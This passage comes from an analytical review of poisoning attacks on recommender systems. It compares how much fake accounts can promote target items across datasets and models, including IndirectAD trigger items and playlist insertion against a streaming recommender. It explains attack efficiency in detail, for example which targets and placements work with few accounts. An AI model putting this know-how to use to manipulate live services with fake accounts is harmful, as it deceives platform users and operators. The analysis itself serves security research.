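| NeuMF, MovieLens-100K, unpopular targets, 5% | 12% |
| WRMF, MovieLens-1M, five targets, 1% | 3% |

On Yelp, optimization matters most when the attacker has few accounts. With 115, the fillers hardly matter.

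The difference between Last.fm and MovieLens-100K probably comes partly from the more varied fillers that the poison model uses on Last.fm, and partly from how Huang and colleagues prepared the data. They removed every artist with fewer than ten listeners from Last.fm, so even a randomly chosen filler links the target to at least ten real users. MovieLens-100K keeps films that almost nobody has rated, so a random filler may link the target to few or no real users. The poison model avoids such films because it picks items with high predicted scores.

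The filter also changes what "unpopular" means. Unpopular targets have fewer than 6 ratings on MovieLens-100K and fewer than 12 on Last.fm. Since every remaining artist has at least ten listeners, an unpopular artist has ten or eleven. That is a larger starting audience than an unpopular film has, which makes it easier for random profiles to promote the artist.

Random profiles have no measurable effect on WRMF. With them, the hit ratio on MovieLens-1M is 0.06 percentage points higher than without an attack, which is well within the reported variation of 0.5 to 0.7 points. Xie and colleagues say handmade attacks are weak because they do not optimize the attacker's objective. The training loss is another reason.

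### Why empty cells protect an item

WRMF also fits empty cells, so real users who never interacted with an item still help determine its factors. The one-factor example from the discussion of PGA had three raters with factors 1, 1 and 2, a fake user with factor 2, and $\lambda = 1$. These values gave $A = 11$, so raising the fake user's rating by one point moved the item's factor by $2/11$.

Under WRMF, a fake user with factor $z$ and click weight $w$ moves the item's factor by

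$$\frac{w\,z}{A}, \qquad A = \lambda + \sum_{u} w_u x_u^2,$$

for each unit of change in the fake entry, with the users' factors held still. The sum now runs over everyone, fake users included. Suppose that the service has 1,000 more real users, each with a factor of 1, who have never clicked the item. Each of them has a weight of 1.

| Weight of a click | $A$ | Movement of the item's factor |
|---|---|---|
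| Empty cells ignored | 11 | 0.182 |
| 41 (one full viewing in the original WRMF paper) | 1,411 | 0.058 |
| 20 (Tang and colleagues' synthetic test) | 1,201 | 0.033 |
| 2 (Tang and colleagues' illustration) | 1,021 | 0.004 |

The fake entry has 3 to 46 times less influence than before. Clicks and stars are different units, so these ratios are rough, but a click also has a smaller range because it cannot exceed 1.

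NeuMF falls between the two cases because it samples four empty cells for every click. On MovieLens-100K, that gives an obscure film about 250 zeros in each pass over the data, compared with 47 fake clicks at an attack size of 5 percent. On Last.fm, an obscure artist gets about 95 zeros and 35 fake clicks, which may be another reason random profiles work better there. The pattern is loose, though, since MovieLens-1M has about four zeros per fake click, fewer than MovieLens-100K, yet random profiles gain no more per account there.

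The models also rank items by different quantities. Plain MF predicts how many stars a user would give. With 58 fake ratings added to its 20 real ones, a typical Yelp business has mostly 5-star ratings and can outrank a well-known business that people rate at 4. WRMF and NeuMF predict whether a user would click, so the number of clicks matters, and 78 clicks is still few compared with the thousands a well-known item has.

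This explanation is inferred from the loss functions. None of the studies in the first table trains plain MF and WRMF on the same data and attacks both, and in WRMF, rival items also have zeros that lower their scores. The explanation also doesn't account for all the plain MF results. Items in the Amazon music data have fewer ratings than Yelp businesses and should be easier to promote, yet each fake account gains fewer people there.

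If the inference is right, an attacker targeting WRMF needs about twice as many accounts when the number of real users doubles, because the number of zeros doubles too. A percentage is therefore a sensible unit for attack size. Under plain MF, Shams and Leith's experiments suggest that the effect depends on the number of fake accounts relative to the number of people who have rated the target, so 0.5 percent may overstate what an attacker would need on a larger service.

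### List length, number of targets and catalogue size

The hit ratio rises almost in proportion to the length of the recommendation list. Huang and colleagues used nine fake accounts to promote unpopular films on MovieLens-100K and reached 0.12 percent of users with lists of five, 0.19 percent with lists of ten and 0.42 percent with lists of 20. IndirectAD, the attack from Mao and colleagues, reached 0.19 percent of its target group with lists of ten, 0.40 percent with lists of 20 and about 0.8 percent with lists of 50.

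Using five targets also raises the hit ratio. Dividing by five and scaling the list down to ten places makes the results roughly comparable. This turns the 1.9 users per account on MovieLens-1M into about 0.2, and the 3.9 on Gowalla into 0.16. The NeuMF results from Huang and colleagues, which need no adjustment, range from 0.16 to 0.44, and IndirectAD reaches about 0.6. The MF results remain at 30 and 45, so an account in the plain MF tests still gains at least 50 times as many people as one in the tests on click models.

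Tang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both ran RevAdv against WRMF on Gowalla, with five targets and an attack size of 1 percent, but their results differ widely. In the original test, by Tang and colleagues, the attack gained between 1.8 and 3.9 people per account, depending on how popular the targets were. In the later test, it gained 0.16. The longer lists in the original test explain a factor of about 2.5, which leaves a gap of more than fourfold. Xie and colleagues cap each account at 33 clicks, and the two versions may differ in how many training steps they unroll, but neither paper isolates these effects.

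Studies that use the same dataset can prepare it differently. Huang and colleagues count all million ratings in MovieLens-1M as clicks, or about 166 per user. Xie and colleagues keep only the 5-star ratings, which leaves 38 per user. In sparser data, a fake click competes with fewer real ones, and Huang and colleagues suggest that sparsity makes the recommender less stable and easier to attack.

Catalogue size may also affect how much fake users can promote an item. Xie and colleagues found that a graph-based recommender's hit ratio rose faster with attack size on MovieLens-1M than on Gowalla. They attribute this to the number of items, since a target competes with 3,232 films on MovieLens and 14,007 venues on Gowalla. The very small gains on Amazon-book, which has 91,599 items, fit this explanation, but Yelp has the largest gains of all despite listing 25,229 businesses. A large catalogue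 may make promotion harder within one type of model, but the type of model seems to matter more.

### Popular and unpopular targets

The attack raises the hit ratio of unpopular items by a larger factor than that of random ones. Huang and colleagues call this encouraging for attackers, who usually want to promote unpopular items. But unpopular items gain more people than random ones on only one of the three datasets. On MovieLens-100K, the attack gets an unpopular film recommended to 19 more people and a random film to 12 more. The gains for unpopular and random items are 11 and 15 people on Last.fm, and 36 and 50 on MovieLens-1M.

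On WRMF, popular targets have a much larger advantage. With 60 fake accounts, RevAdv gets a film from the most popular fifth of the MovieLens catalogue recommended to 142 more people, compared with 14 more for a film from the rest of the catalogue. The less popular films gain more in relative terms, since their hit ratio almost doubles, from 0.26 to 0.49 percent, while that of the popular films rises by a quarter.

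The starting position of popular items may also help explain this, along with distance in the latent space and the zeros in WRMF's loss. Popular items are more often close to the cutoff for recommendation lists, and an item just outside many lists needs only a small increase in score to enter them.

IndirectAD reports a less regular relationship between a book's popularity and the attack's effect. On the Amazon books data, ten fake accounts raised the hit ratio by 0.30 percentage points for the most popular 5 percent of books, 0.40 for the next 20 percent, 0.09 for the next 25 percent, and 0.15 for the least popular half. Mao and colleagues attribute this to measuring popularity over all users, while the attack targets one group with its own tastes.

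### Attacks with ten accounts or fewer

On a service with a million users, an attack size of 1 percent means 10,000 fake accounts. Mao and colleagues designed IndirectAD for attack sizes of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. It promotes the target item through a "trigger item" that is easier to promote. In their small datasets, these percentages come to between 1 and 15 accounts. The true shares are even smaller, because they calculate the percentages from the half of the users that the attacker sees, while the victim trains on all users.

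On the Amazon books data, ten fake accounts raised the target's hit ratio (HR@20) on WRMF from zero to 1.14 percent. All the hit ratios in this test are multiples of 0.0952 percent, which implies a target group of about 1,050 people. The attack therefore reached 12 people with ten accounts and four people with five. On data from the games service Steam, the same reasoning gives a target group of 847 people, and the attack on WRMF reached seven of them with either 7 or 15 accounts.

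These gains per account are respectable, but the counts are low enough for chance to matter. For MovieLens-1M, Mao and colleagues list the hit ratio without an attack twice, and the two values for Mult-VAE differ by 0.63 percentage points, or about six people. With three accounts, IndirectAD gained about three people on that model. Its gain of 11 people on WRMF is clearer, since the two values without an attack differ by four or five people there.

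IndirectAD seems to have an advantage over the earlier attack from Tang and colleagues with ten accounts, but these results do not establish one with five. In the main test on the books data, the earlier attack reached nobody on WRMF, even with ten accounts, and it also reached nobody when the target group was a random third of the users. But in a later test, again with WRMF and randomly chosen target users, it reached 0.31 percent of them with ten accounts, compared with 0.74 percent for IndirectAD. With five accounts, the figures were 0.15 and 0.19 percent, a difference within the variation between runs.

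IndirectAD reached more people in a random group of users than in a group with similar tastes, because the random group is much larger. It reached 29 people if the random group is a third of all users (7,322 people), or 15 if it is a third of the half that the attacker sees (3,661 people), compared with 12 in the group with similar tastes. Mao and colleagues report that the attack is less effective for the random group because the hit ratio falls from 1.14 to 0.40 percent, but an attacker who only wants a wide audience would do at least as well with that group.

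Choosing the trigger item well accounts for part of the gain. When Mao and colleagues picked a trigger only because the target group ranked it higher than other users did, ten accounts reached 0.53 percent of the group instead of 1.14 percent. Testing every book as a trigger took 3.4 hours, but testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95 percent of the hit ratio.

### Larger and deployed systems

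None of these experiments attacks a live service. The gain per fake account is smallest on the largest dataset in the table, which has 52,643 users. Mao and colleagues state that their results are not direct evidence about industrial platforms, where an attacker would also face registration limits, bot detection and checks on the timing of activity.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner come closest to testing a deployed system. They study fans who add one song to their own playlists so that a streaming service will recommend it to others. The model is a version of one that Deezer, a large music service, has used for all its users, retrained on a dataset of a million Spotify playlists. It learns the order of songs with a transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, so it is neither matrix factorization nor neural collaborative filtering. The fans are also real users with real playlists.

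Their measure of success, amplification, is the same as users gained per account but counts playlists instead of users. It reached up to 25 with 60 playlists. If the training data has about a million playlists, those 60 are 0.006 percent of it, and an amplification of 25 puts the song in about 0.15 percent of recommendation lists. Songs that occur equally often in the training data have an average amplification of roughly 0.6, about 40 times lower.

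Simply inserting the song again achieved little, since putting it at the same position in every playlist was largely ineffective. The strategies that worked placed it right before a popular song or right after a rare one. After a rare song, there are few other candidates for the next song, so a single playlist can be enough to change the prediction. Obscure items in plain MF are vulnerable for a similar reason. This suggests that even a large service can have weak spots that a few dozen accounts could exploit, although the experiment does not test whether the service's own checks would catch fake accounts.
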